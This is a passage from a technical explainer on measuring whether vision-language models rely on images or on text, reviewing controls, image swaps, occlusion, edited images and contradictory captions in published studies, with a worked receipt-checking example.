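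Removing the images changed 16.3% of Hulu-Med 4B's results but had almost no net effect on its accuracy. Xun and colleagues use this model to show how changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a net figure. These changes may be only noise, however. A model guessing at random among five options in both runs would be right only in the first run on 16% of questions and right only in the second on another 16%. Running each model twice with the images in place would show how many results change even when the input stays the same.

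For the six commercial models, adding images raised scores by 38.1 points on questions with chemical structures and 24.4 on those with charts, graphs or tables, but only 9.2 on those with X-rays and other scans. A question about a scan often describes the patient's age, symptoms and test results, which may be enough to identify the disease, whereas a question about a chart usually says what to find without giving the numbers. Scores on illustrated medical exams are therefore weak evidence that a system can read an X-ray, which adds to the doubts about general models in the previous section.

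The effect also ranged from 5.7 points on the doctors' exam to 39.8 on the exam for public health nurses. The second figure comes from just 36 questions, but the gain was also large on the pharmacists' exams, at 31.6 points across 430 questions.

### Removing the question

Testers run the image-only control less often. Kołos and colleagues ran both controls on the 1,960 questions in PoVisLE's test set. In the image-only control, the models still received the options for multiple-choice questions, but for yes/no questions the only text they received was an instruction to answer yes or no. The table gives the results for two models.

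| Model and run | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning), both inputs | 65.9 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
| Without question | 56.0 | 51.5 | 0.0 |
| Without image | 29.1 | 54.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.4, both inputs | 62.5 | 78.7 | 56.6 |
| Without question | 47.7 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Without image | 24.0 | 52.2 | 7.6 |
| Random choice | 0.4 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen lost only ten points on multiple choice when it saw the image and options but not the question. If a photograph shows a castle and the options are four names of castles, the question is easy to guess. In other cases, only one option may fit the picture. While writing the test, Kołos and colleagues revised questions that models often got right from the image and options alone, but much of the problem remained.

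The multiple-choice questions can still test whether a model recognizes the castle, but correct answers are poor evidence that it understood the question. The zero on open-ended questions is less informative than it looks, because a model given only a photograph cannot determine which fact to name.

Asking open-ended questions removes this shortcut. When DatologyAI removed the answer options from AI2D's multiple-choice questions, average accuracy across its 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Likewise, if the expense company needs the total printed on the receipt, it should ask for that total instead of offering four amounts, only one of which appears on the receipt.

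### When the image gives the answer away

An image can contain a shortcut unrelated to the question. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found a clear case in TUBench, which tests whether a system recognizes that it can't answer a question. TUBench makes questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, so a system could learn that a table with blank cells means "unanswerable" without knowing the question.

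He and Chen looked for such cues by training probes, which are small neural networks, to predict whether a question was answerable. The probes used the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the model had received only the text or only the image. The table lists each probe's average accuracy first, then its accuracy on the easiest group of questions.

| Test set | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
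| UNK-VQA | 54.0 / 61.5 | 52.6 / 58.1 |
| MM-UPD | 90.2 / 99.8 | 54.4 / 74.7 |
| TUBench | 68.7 / 77.9 | 60.9 / 99.7 |
| VAD-R | 48.2 / 50.0 | 47.6 / 48.8 |

TUBench's image-only probe averaged 60.9%, which would have caused little alarm, but it was almost perfect on one group of items. A tester should therefore report controls separately for each way of making test items. In MM-UPD, the leak is mainly in the question and its options.

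VAD-R is He and Chen's own set, which uses unedited photographs. Its text-only result of about 50% is partly due to how they built the set. They trained a text-only probe on vectors from the same Qwen model and kept the 8,357 of 30,386 questions whose labels were hardest for the probe to predict. A similar probe's later failure to predict those labels is therefore not independent evidence that the text contains no cues. A probe built on another model would be a better check.

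The expense company's test could easily have the same problem as TUBench. If the company made false claims by editing the amounts on receipt images, the edits might leave a different font or a smooth patch behind the digits, and the checker could learn to detect editing. Changing the typed claims instead would leave the receipts untouched. The new amounts should be no rounder than the real ones, though, or the checker could learn to spot false claims from the text alone.

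### Repeating the controls on photographs

The text-only control gives a better measure of what a phone camera costs. Suppose the checker is right 80% of the time on scans, 74% on photographs of the same receipts and 60% with no receipt at all. Its retention is 74/80, or 0.93. But the scans added only 20 points to what the claims alone could yield, and the photographs added 14. The part of its performance that depends on the receipt fell by 30%:

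(74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.70

The company needs a new image-only run for the photographs, but not a new text-only run, because the text in a matched pair is the same. If staff photographed all the false claims for the test at one desk, the model could identify them from the desk in the background, a cue that the scans of the same receipts didn't contain.

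## Changing the image while the question stays fixed

The result of a text-only control can depend on how the tester removes the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on 400 medical questions with the real image, a plain grey image and no image. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and of a version trained further on medical images and questions.

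| Model | Real image | Grey image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| With further medical training | 58.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 |

Without an image, the original model lost 22 points and the retrained one lost 4, so the retrained model seems to hardly use its images. But with a grey image, their losses were similar, at 13.0 and 12.5 points respectively. Some models can't be tested without an image. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) uses a grey image for Molmo-7B-D because that model returned nothing without an image.

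Even a reliable removal test puts the model in an unusual situation, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary answer was based on the evidence in the image. A more direct test keeps the question the same and gives the model another normal image for which the tester knows the correct answer. A model that uses the evidence should change its answer only when the evidence changes.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

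*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Five were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image and was built on the X-ray encoder RAD-DINO.

The test had 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a finding such as pneumonia was present, and 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues kept each question fixed and changed the image in several ways:

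- They swapped in another patient's X-ray, with either the same label or the opposite label for the finding.
- Where a radiologist had marked the evidence, they put a black box over that region, or over a region of equal size elsewhere.
- They removed the X-ray, or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat.

Suppose a system is asked whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and it correctly answers Yes. A same-label swap replaces the image with an X-ray of another patient who has a collapsed lung, so the system should still answer Yes. An opposite-label swap replaces it with an X-ray of a patient who doesn't, so the system should answer No. If it answers Yes both times, it is right about one of the two new patients, which is no better than a system that always answers Yes.

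Lotfinia and colleagues calculate three rates from the finding questions that a system answered correctly on the original X-ray:

Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) = % of answers that stay the same after a same-label swap

Opposite-label flip rate (OFR) = % of answers that change after an opposite-label swap

Swap specificity premium (SSP) = OFR − (100 − UAR)

Qwen3-VL-32B answered 1,150 of these questions correctly. It changed 25.7% of those answers after same-label swaps, which leave the correct answer the same, and 48.4% after opposite-label swaps. Its premium, the difference between these rates, is 22.7 points.

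There are only two possible answers, so a system that answered correctly for the original patient should keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap. Qwen was therefore correct for 74.3% of one group of new patients and 48.4% of the other, an average of about 61%. A system that ignores the image averages 50% and has a premium of zero, while a perfect system has a premium of 100.

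| System | Accuracy, all questions | UAR | OFR | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2 (finding questions only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

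Qwen was more accurate than MedGemma overall but had a smaller premium. Its lead came entirely from the report sentences, where, judging from the counts, it was right about 73% of the time and MedGemma about 34%. Lotfinia and colleagues used sentences with an inserted error in 576 of the 696 questions, so always answering No would have scored 83%. MedGemma did better on the finding questions, with about 67% to Qwen's 62%.

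LLaVA-Med-7B said Yes to every question it answered, so no swap could change its answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answer about as often after same-label swaps (13.6%) as after opposite-label ones (15.0%), and the 95% interval for its premium runs from −1.0 to 3.9. Lotfinia and colleagues label Mistral "unstable", which may be misleading because it answered No to about 92% of the finding questions. Its occasional Yes answers depended on the image but had little to do with whether the finding was present.

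Qwen's 48.4% is below the 50% expected from guessing at random, partly because the rate counts only questions that the system first answered correctly. Suppose a system answers Yes to every question about atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. It is right about every patient who has the condition, and all of those answers become wrong after an opposite-label swap. For patients without it, the same Yes would become right after the swap, but these cases don't count because the original answer was wrong. The premium allows for this by including the same-label swaps.

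On atelectasis, three of the four systems with clearly positive premiums changed only 2.3% to 5.7% of their correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label. On pneumonia and consolidation, all four changed between 66.7% and 91.6%. A hospital therefore needs the rates for each finding, since a system can rely on the image for one disease and hardly use it for another.

The noise and cat images also show how little a removal test can reveal. The three vision-language models with positive premiums either declined to answer the finding questions or answered No. Gemma responded to the cat image 1,562 times with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When a model answers only No, its accuracy equals the share of answered questions whose correct answer is No. The RAD-DINO classifier, which can't decline, answered Yes to 84% of the questions about the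 cat image.

### Covering the evidence

The occlusion test used 452 questions about findings that were present and that a radiologist had marked with a box. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed when a black rectangle covered the marked region, a matched region (usually the same place on the other side of the chest) or a far corner of the image.

| System | Marked region | Matched region | Far corner |
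|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

X-rays don't normally contain black rectangles, so adding one can change a model's answer even if it hides nothing important. Covering a matched region away from the evidence measures this effect. For Qwen, this changed nearly as many answers as covering the evidence did, with a difference of only 4.0 points. That difference may understate the effect of hiding the evidence, because a box on the other side can also hide real evidence when a disease affects both lungs.

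The RAD-DINO classifier had the highest premium in the swap test but changed the fewest answers here. A system can therefore use the image without depending on the marked region. A finding may extend beyond its box, and in 176 of the 452 cases the X-ray had at least one other marked box that stayed visible. The boxes were also imperfect. Two radiologists checked a sample of 120, and one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that 47 did.

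Radiologists don't always need the marked region either. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two of them to judge X-rays with the region covered, using the rest of the image. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%. These results are too far apart to give an obvious target rate for a good system, and Lotfinia and colleagues sensibly classify the systems by the swaps alone.

Occlusion can also test written reports. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the image region corresponding to each phrase of a generated report, disrupts that region and regenerates the report. Another model finds the region, so a phrase may stay unchanged because the method disrupted the wrong region.

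### Confidence and the radiologists' scores

In the audit, high confidence was no sign that an answer came from the marked region. For all four systems with positive premiums, average confidence was lower on the correct answers that changed when a box covered the evidence than on those that stayed the same. Qwen's was 82.3% on the answers that changed and 93.5% on the others. This isn't surprising, because a small disturbance can more easily change an answer whose confidence was already close to 50%. The audit therefore doesn't support the idea that a hospital could find the answers that depend on the evidence by keeping only the confident ones.

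Two radiologists also read 200 unaltered X-rays, half with the finding and half without. One was right on 86.0% of them and the other on 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw each X-ray at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received it at 224 by 224.

A separate set of 80 X-rays all showed the finding. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering Yes every time, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. The set was unusually hard because Lotfinia and colleagues had deliberately included many cases that models got wrong. Even so, a comparison with doctors means little if every patient in the test has the disease.

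### What else changes with the patient

The swapped X-rays either matched the originals or differed from them on one label, but the patients could also differ in their other diseases, the tubes in their chests and the direction from which the X-ray was taken (the view). Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, so a system could rely on signs of severe illness instead of the finding. On 680 questions where all three X-rays had the same view, the four positive premiums ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on the full set. Some of the premium on the full set may therefore have come from differences in view, although the smaller set may also contain a different mix of findings.

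Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, so some swaps may have had the wrong expected answer. But the broad result held on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital. The same four systems had positive premiums there, and LLaVA-Med and Mistral failed in the same ways.

Lotfinia and colleagues did not test closed models because they wanted token probabilities and fixed settings. Swapping images requires only the model's answers, and Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had already used it on closed models in *The Illusion of Readiness*. In 40 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

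Gu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the new images would have kept its old answers and been wrong almost every time, whereas GPT-5 seems to have followed the new image on about half of the questions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder. A same-label swap, with another picture of the original disease, would have shown how much accuracy the models lost just because the picture was new.

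Swapping the image can also leave the correct answer unchanged. Zafar and colleagues replaced images with similar-looking ones and report that accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical tests, compared with 48 to 61 on general ones. Their method picks the most similar image with a different recorded answer, but that answer may belong to a different question. An X-ray recorded as "no" for a fracture might still show pneumonia. In the training data they built this way, similarity between paired images went as high as 1.00, so some replacements may have been almost identical to the originals. The small drop on medical tests could therefore mean either that the models ignored the images or that the correct answer often stayed the same.

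### Editing one detail

Editing the original image avoids most of these problems because the two versions can be made to differ only in the detail that decides the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 image pairs in which the edit changes a familiar count, such as the number of legs on an animal. Qwen-3B, a small model, was right on 138 of the originals but only six of the edited images. On 131 of those 138, it repeated its original answer after the edit. Asking it to "count the legs" barely helped, since it still repeated the old answer in 120 of 132 cases.

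*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) likewise found that wrong answers about edited images often matched what people would expect. Both results come from pictures that contradict strong expectations, such as that a dog has four legs. They probably overstate the problem for receipts, because there is no usual price for a dinner.

Making good image pairs takes careful work. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) describes *VisualSwap*, a set of 800 pairs for which people choose the detail to change, guide the editing software and refine the result. The question must make sense for both images, the layout and style must stay the same, and the correct answer must change. Editing software can also leave traces, so *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) passes the unedited picture through the same image generator with an instruction to preserve its content.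 A model then can't tell the two pictures apart by the generator's style alone.

The closest published test for documents uses charts. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to turn each chart into data and drawing code. It then redrew the chart with the original data as a control and made ten versions with different data. The questions stayed the same unless the new data made them invalid. A program calculated the new answers from the data, so nobody had to read them off the charts.

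The table gives two models' accuracy on easier charts from ChartQA and harder ones from ChartMuseum.

| Model and test | Original | Redrawn | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ChartQA | 92.7 | 94.7 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.4, ChartMuseum | 70.4 | 71.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChartQA | 94.7 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChartMuseum | 73.2 | 70.4 | 52.9 |

On ChartMuseum, GPT-5.4 scored 16.4 points lower on charts with new data than on the redrawn charts. Redrawing can't explain this drop, but the new data may have made some questions harder. To help separate the causes, Jiang and colleagues sort the errors that follow a correct answer on the original chart. A stale prediction repeats the old answer. A noisy update is a different wrong answer, which suggests that the model responded to the change but misread the chart or miscalculated.

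### One amount on a receipt

The company can apply the same method to its expense checker. It takes a digital receipt for 48.50 and makes a copy with the total changed to 43.50. It prints both on the same paper and photographs them with the same phone, from the same position and in the same light, then photographs the original a second time. The typed claim is 48.50 throughout. The checker should return "matches" for both photographs of the original and "doesn't match" for the photograph of the edited copy.

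The second photograph of the original does the job of a same-label swap, but with a much smaller change, since the amount, restaurant and layout all stay the same. The company can repeat the test on scans. Here are some invented results for receipts that the checker first judged correctly:

| Capture | Answers changed, same receipt again | Answers changed, edited receipt | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
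| Scan | 1% | 96% | 95 |
| Photograph | 6% | 81% | 75 |

In this example, photographing the receipts reduces the checker's ability to follow the amount by 20 points. A person should confirm that the edited digit is readable in each photograph. Varying the size of the edit also helps. Changing 48.50 to 43.50 tests whether the checker can distinguish an 8 from a 3, and changing it to 91.20 tests whether the checker uses the total at all.

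If only the total changes, the items on the receipt will no longer add up to it, and the checker might detect the bad sum instead of comparing the total with the claim. The company can avoid this by also lowering one item by 5.00, or by using receipts that show only a total. It should save both versions with the same software and compare the files before printing to confirm that nothing outside the edited areas differs. *VDE Bench* (2026) sets the same requirement for software that edits documents. The company should also pair some edited receipts with claims for 43.50, so that signs of editing don't predict a mismatch.

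No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have edited one amount on a receipt and photographed both versions, though an older or less visible one may exist. Several come close. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) changes a receipt total from $50 to $500, but in the question rather than the image. *ForensicHub* (2025) describes sets of altered receipts, some photographed, that researchers use to test whether software can detect tampering. ReceiptBench, from *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), has 10,000 real financial documents, but its developers did not test severely damaged images.

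When the checker accepts an edited receipt, the company should ask it for the total again without giving it the claim. If it answers 48.50, it probably misread the 3 as an 8. If it answers 43.50, it can read the receipt, and the typed claim may have overridden what it read.

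## Changing the text while the image stays fixed

If a typed claim can override an amount that the checker read correctly, the company needs to know how easily words change the checker's answers. To find out, it has to keep the receipt the same and change the text that comes with it. Suppose the app also lets employees add a note. For a receipt of 43.50 and a claim of 48.50, the correct answer is "doesn't match", and the company can test three changes:

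| Change to the text | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | "Is the claimed amount the total on the receipt?" replaces "Does the claim match the receipt?" | Same answer |
| Irrelevant addition | A note says "The taxi home cost 48.50" | Same answer |
| Contradiction | A note says "The receipt total is 48.50" | Same answer, ideally with a warning that the note and receipt disagree |

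Sometimes, though, the text is better evidence than the image. If glare hides the total, the bank's record of the card payment is more reliable than a guess at the digits, and a system that receives the record should follow it. The employee's note is less trustworthy because it comes from the person making the claim. If the note is the only other evidence, the checker should ask for another photograph. A tester therefore has to decide before the test which source the system should follow in each case.

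### New wording, same meaning

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether chest X-rays were abnormal. Each X-ray came with a text report, and they worded the task in four ways: a plain question, step-by-step instructions to an assistant, a formal consultation request and a checklist. They measured agreement between the four answers with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

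Kappa was 0.80 for Qwen2-VL-7B, 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.75 for GPT-5, but 0.39 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.05 for Janus-Pro. A model can have high agreement without using the X-ray. Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest kappa, but its accuracy from the X-ray alone was 50%, which is chance level. It probably read the report the same way each time.

Some of the disagreement may have causes other than wording. GPT-5 ran at its default temperature, which lets answers vary between runs. The paper also uses the same label for the step-by-step prompt and for one that tells the model to put the image before the report. If these are the same prompt, the four wordings don't mean quite the same thing.

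The company should therefore run one wording several times for comparison, just as it would repeat one image. It should also ask a reversed question, such as "Do the claim and the receipt differ?", which changes the correct answer from No to Yes. Without the reversed question, a checker that outputs No every time would look perfectly consistent.

### Questions that change more than their wording

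Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, describe their benchmark as phrasing-controlled, but it isn't a paraphrase test. They collected 540 images and the original questions from 21 public test sets, then had Gemini models write four new questions about each image:

- a harder rewrite of the original question
- a question that combines smaller ones generated in a single pass
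- a question that combines the original with smaller ones from a step-by-step chat
- a question written from the image alone

The new questions often ask for different information, so their answers differ too. The table gives accuracy for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Original question | Harder rewrite | Written from image alone | Original question, image removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 46.1 | 35.9 | not run |
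| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 41.7 | 31.6 | not run |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 8.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 | 5.2 |

Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, scored highest on these questions, although Singla and colleagues say that open models fell furthest.

The new questions are also harder, so the drop doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. On a five-point difficulty scale, Claude gave the original questions an average of 2.50 and the questions written from the image alone 4.07. Human reviewers accepted 57.2% of Gemini's own answers to these harder questions and corrected the rest, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 35.9% when it took the test. Ambiguous questions or strict scoring could explain part of that gap.

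Removing the image gave a clearer result. Six small open models scored 39.8% to 69.3% on the original questions with the images, but only 5.2% to 8.7% without them, a loss of 34 to 61 points. Guessing from the text therefore explains little of their accuracy on these questions. The frontier models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy without images, but several of those tests were multiple choice. Singla and colleagues didn't run the no-image control on commercial models, partly because of the cost, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions.

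### Irrelevant text

To measure the effect of irrelevant text, a tester first has to check that the text is irrelevant. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Moground*, had a model write multiple-choice questions about captioned photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. A model then answered each question from the image alone, the caption alone and both together. They kept an image question only if the model was right with the image alone and with both inputs, but wrong with the caption alone. They filtered caption questions the same way, with the roles of image and caption swapped.

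This filter rejected 74.5% of the 14,373 candidates. Two of the researchers checked 250 of the remaining questions by hand. One judged that 97.6% of them met the rule, and the other judged that 96.8% did.

They then tested seven open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For image questions, the distraction rate is

Distraction rate = correct answers that become wrong when the caption is added / all correct answers from the image alone

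It ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Across the models, it averaged 11.3% on charts, 10.5% on medical scans and 6.8% on photographs.

The meaning of the captions explains only part of this. The average was 7.8% with the real captions, 5.8% with captions from other images, 5.6% with the same words in random order, and 3.6% with meaningless filler of the same length. So almost half of the changes might have happened with any added text. A company that tests its checker with distracting notes should also test it with neutral notes of the same length.

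Captions turned 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's right answers into wrong ones and 107 of its wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy fell by only one point.

Zhou and colleagues also wrote 63 harder image questions by hand, with captions meant to mislead the model. One asks for a value on a chart of chewing-gum exports in 2017. Its caption gives the average for developed EU countries that year, which is one of the wrong options. The captions changed 27.4% of the open models' correct answers on average, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The last two figures represent only about five and seven questions, so they don't show which of those two models is better.

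Irrelevant images can cause errors too. On a set that combined questions about photographs with school reading exams, four of the seven open models were distracted more by images and two by captions, while InternVL3-8B was about even. Models tended to be more easily distracted when answering from the input they handled less well (a correlation of 0.86 across the seven). The input a model handles less well may depend on the test, because the exam passages and the photograph questions weren't equally difficult.

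In a separate experiment, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports from the patient's past. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. Accuracy fell more for LLaVA-1.5, from 79% to 66%, and for MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, from 85% to 71%.

Restrepo and colleagues call these reports irrelevant, which is fair for a wrist ultrasound or a knee X-ray. But one of the five was an earlier chest X-ray report that contradicted the current diagnosis, and a radiologist would normally want to see that. The reports also all pointed towards the wrong answer, because they were all normal when the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. Testing old reports that agreed with the current diagnosis would have shown how much of the loss came from the extra length.

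### Text that contradicts the image

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models images along with text that matched the image, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. GPT-4o wrote the matching and contradictory descriptions, and the unrelated passages came from Wikipedia. The prompt warned that the text might be wrong. Without the matching text, a model could do well by ignoring all text.

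To measure preference, the researchers used only the questions for which a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone. They then gave it both inputs and calculated

Text preference = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

The table shows results for 1,000 questions about documents from DocVQA.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with contradictory text | Text preference |
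|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0 | 84.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 73.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 57.5 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4 | 38.2 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 | 10.0 | 87.8 |

Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text", but its strength depends on the model and the task. When the text contradicted the image, eight of the ten models followed the text more often than the image on mathematical problems, seven did so on everyday photographs, and five did so on documents. All ten still lost accuracy on documents, and Qwen2-VL-7B, the most accurate without added text, lost 33 points.

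Restrepo and colleagues found an even larger effect in newer models. They kept each chest X-ray and replaced its report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. When they kept the report and swapped the X-ray instead, GPT-5 still gave the report's diagnosis 82% of the time.

The paper also says that contradictory reports reversed 62% of GPT-5's correct answers. This figure is inconsistent with the accuracies, because a fall from 83% to 18% means that at least 78% of the correct answers became wrong.

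Following the report wasn't necessarily unreasonable. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the report alone and 67% from the X-ray alone. If errors from the two sources are independent and the two disagree, the report is right with probability

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 0.71

In the test, the researchers had swapped the report, so it was always wrong. The labels in this dataset also come from the original reports, which probably makes the reports look more reliable than they are. A hospital would want the system to warn that the report and the X-ray might belong to different patients, but the prompt allowed only Yes or No answers.

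Later work has found exceptions to the preference for text. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), two LLaVA models favoured the text, while InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL favoured the image. The researchers also used pairs of conflicts to check whether a model was following one input or preferred a particular answer. A preference for one answer explained the result for 28% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model. A test with conflicts in only one direction would have counted all of these as following the text.

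The expense company could do the same by asking for the total on each of two receipts. One shows 43.50 with a note saying 48.50, and the other shows 48.50 with a note saying 43.50. If the system answers 48.50 both times, it hasn't consistently followed either the receipt or the note.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) helps to explain the mixed results. It separates the strength of the evidence in each input from the weight a model gives that input. A model can give more weight to images and still follow the text if the text provides much stronger evidence. A model that generally favours images may therefore follow a clearly printed false statement over a blurred digit.

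### Instructions and training

Telling models to rely on the image has had little effect. Deng and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when they told it to focus on the text and 14.2% when they told it to focus on the image. Restrepo and colleagues saw no meaningful change from a similar instruction. When Zhou and colleagues told models that the caption might be irrelevant, distraction rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.3% on their main test questions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 12.0%.

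Input order can also matter. In Phi-3.5, another small open model, putting the text before the image increased the preference for text. The company's tests should therefore use the same input order as the live app.

Deng and colleagues got a larger improvement by training Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 examples, which raised its accuracy on everyday photographs with contradictory text from 50.8% to 82.7%. But its accuracy with matching text fell from 92.8% to 87.0%. A system trained to rely less on misleading text may also rely less on accurate text, which would be a problem if the text were a bank record.

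### Does reliance on text grow as the image gets worse?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who shrank the images in steps while keeping the model and the captions the same. As accuracy from the image alone fell, the distraction rate rose. The correlation was −0.91 over 84 combinations of model, question set and image size. Across all their tests at normal size, the relationship was roughly

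Distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy from the relevant input alone

with both in percent. At 90% accuracy this predicts a distraction rate of about 4%, and at 60% about 11%.

Part of the increase may come from guessing. As an image becomes harder to read, more of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which any added text can easily change. Repeating the test with neutral filler at each image size would show how much of the increase comes from the caption's meaning.

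Other evidence supports this without using worse images. Deng and colleagues found that models followed the text more often when they were confident in their text-only answer and unsure of their image-only one. When they were unsure of both, they often gave a third answer. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave the wrong number of objects in a picture. Models stopped correcting this error as the number of objects grew, which made counting harder without making the image less clear.

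None of these experiments compared scans with phone photographs of the same documents. The company would have to run that comparison itself, starting with receipts whose totals the checker reads correctly from both the scan and the photograph when there is no note. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes a similar filter for its 5,969 test samples, so that a misread image doesn't count as a preference for text.

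Suppose 400 receipts pass this filter. A false note changes 8 answers on the scans and 40 on the photographs, while a neutral note of the same length changes 4 and 12. The content of the false note accounts for about 4 changes on the scans (1%) and 28 on the photographs (7%). Receipts that the checker can read only on the scan need a separate test with the same notes.

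## Measuring how image and text work together

The false-note test used all four combinations of image (scan or photograph) and note (neutral or false). The same design works for any pair of image and text changes, and shows whether they reduce performance more together than their separate effects would suggest.

### A two-by-two test

Suppose the company runs the same receipts through its expense checker four times, as scans and as photographs, with a plain question and with a reworded one that means the same. These are the invented accuracies:

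| | Plain question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 95% | 92% |
| Photograph | 90% | 78% |

Photographing alone costs 5 points and rewording alone costs 3. If the effects simply added up, accuracy in the last cell would be 95 − 5 − 3 = 87%. It is 78%, so

Interaction = 78 − 87 = −9 points

Rewording lowers the score by 3 points on scans but by 12 on photographs. A company that tested rewording and the switch from scans to photographs separately would expect the two together to lower the score by 8 points, when the actual drop would be 17.

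The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Photographing doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, and rewording multiplies it by 1.6. If these effects multiplied, the last cell would have a 16% error rate, and the interaction would be −6 points instead of −9. Statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong answer. The odds in the first three cells are 19, 9 and 11.5. With no interaction on the log-odds scale, the odds in the last cell would be 9 × 11.5 / 19 = 5.4, or about 84.5% accuracy, which is still above the observed 78%. The interaction is negative on all three scales, so it isn't an artifact of choosing one of them.

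Other interactions disappear when the scale changes. Suppose accuracy with the two questions was 98% and 95% on scans, and 96% and 90% on photographs. The interaction is −3 percentage points. But photographing doubles the error rate with both questions, from 2% to 4% and from 5% to 10%, so there is no interaction when errors are compared as ratios.

A ceiling on scores can hide an interaction. If every receipt has large, clear print, the checker may score 100% in all four cells even though each change makes its task harder. With slightly smaller print, either change alone might still be harmless while the two together cause errors. This would look like an interaction, although each change may only have used up part of the same safety margin. Guessing creates a floor, which can bias the result in the opposite direction. If accuracy on a balanced yes/no test is 95% at first and 65% after either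 change, two separate 30-point drops would leave 35% after both. Guessing still gives 50%, so it can produce an apparent interaction of +15 points by itself.

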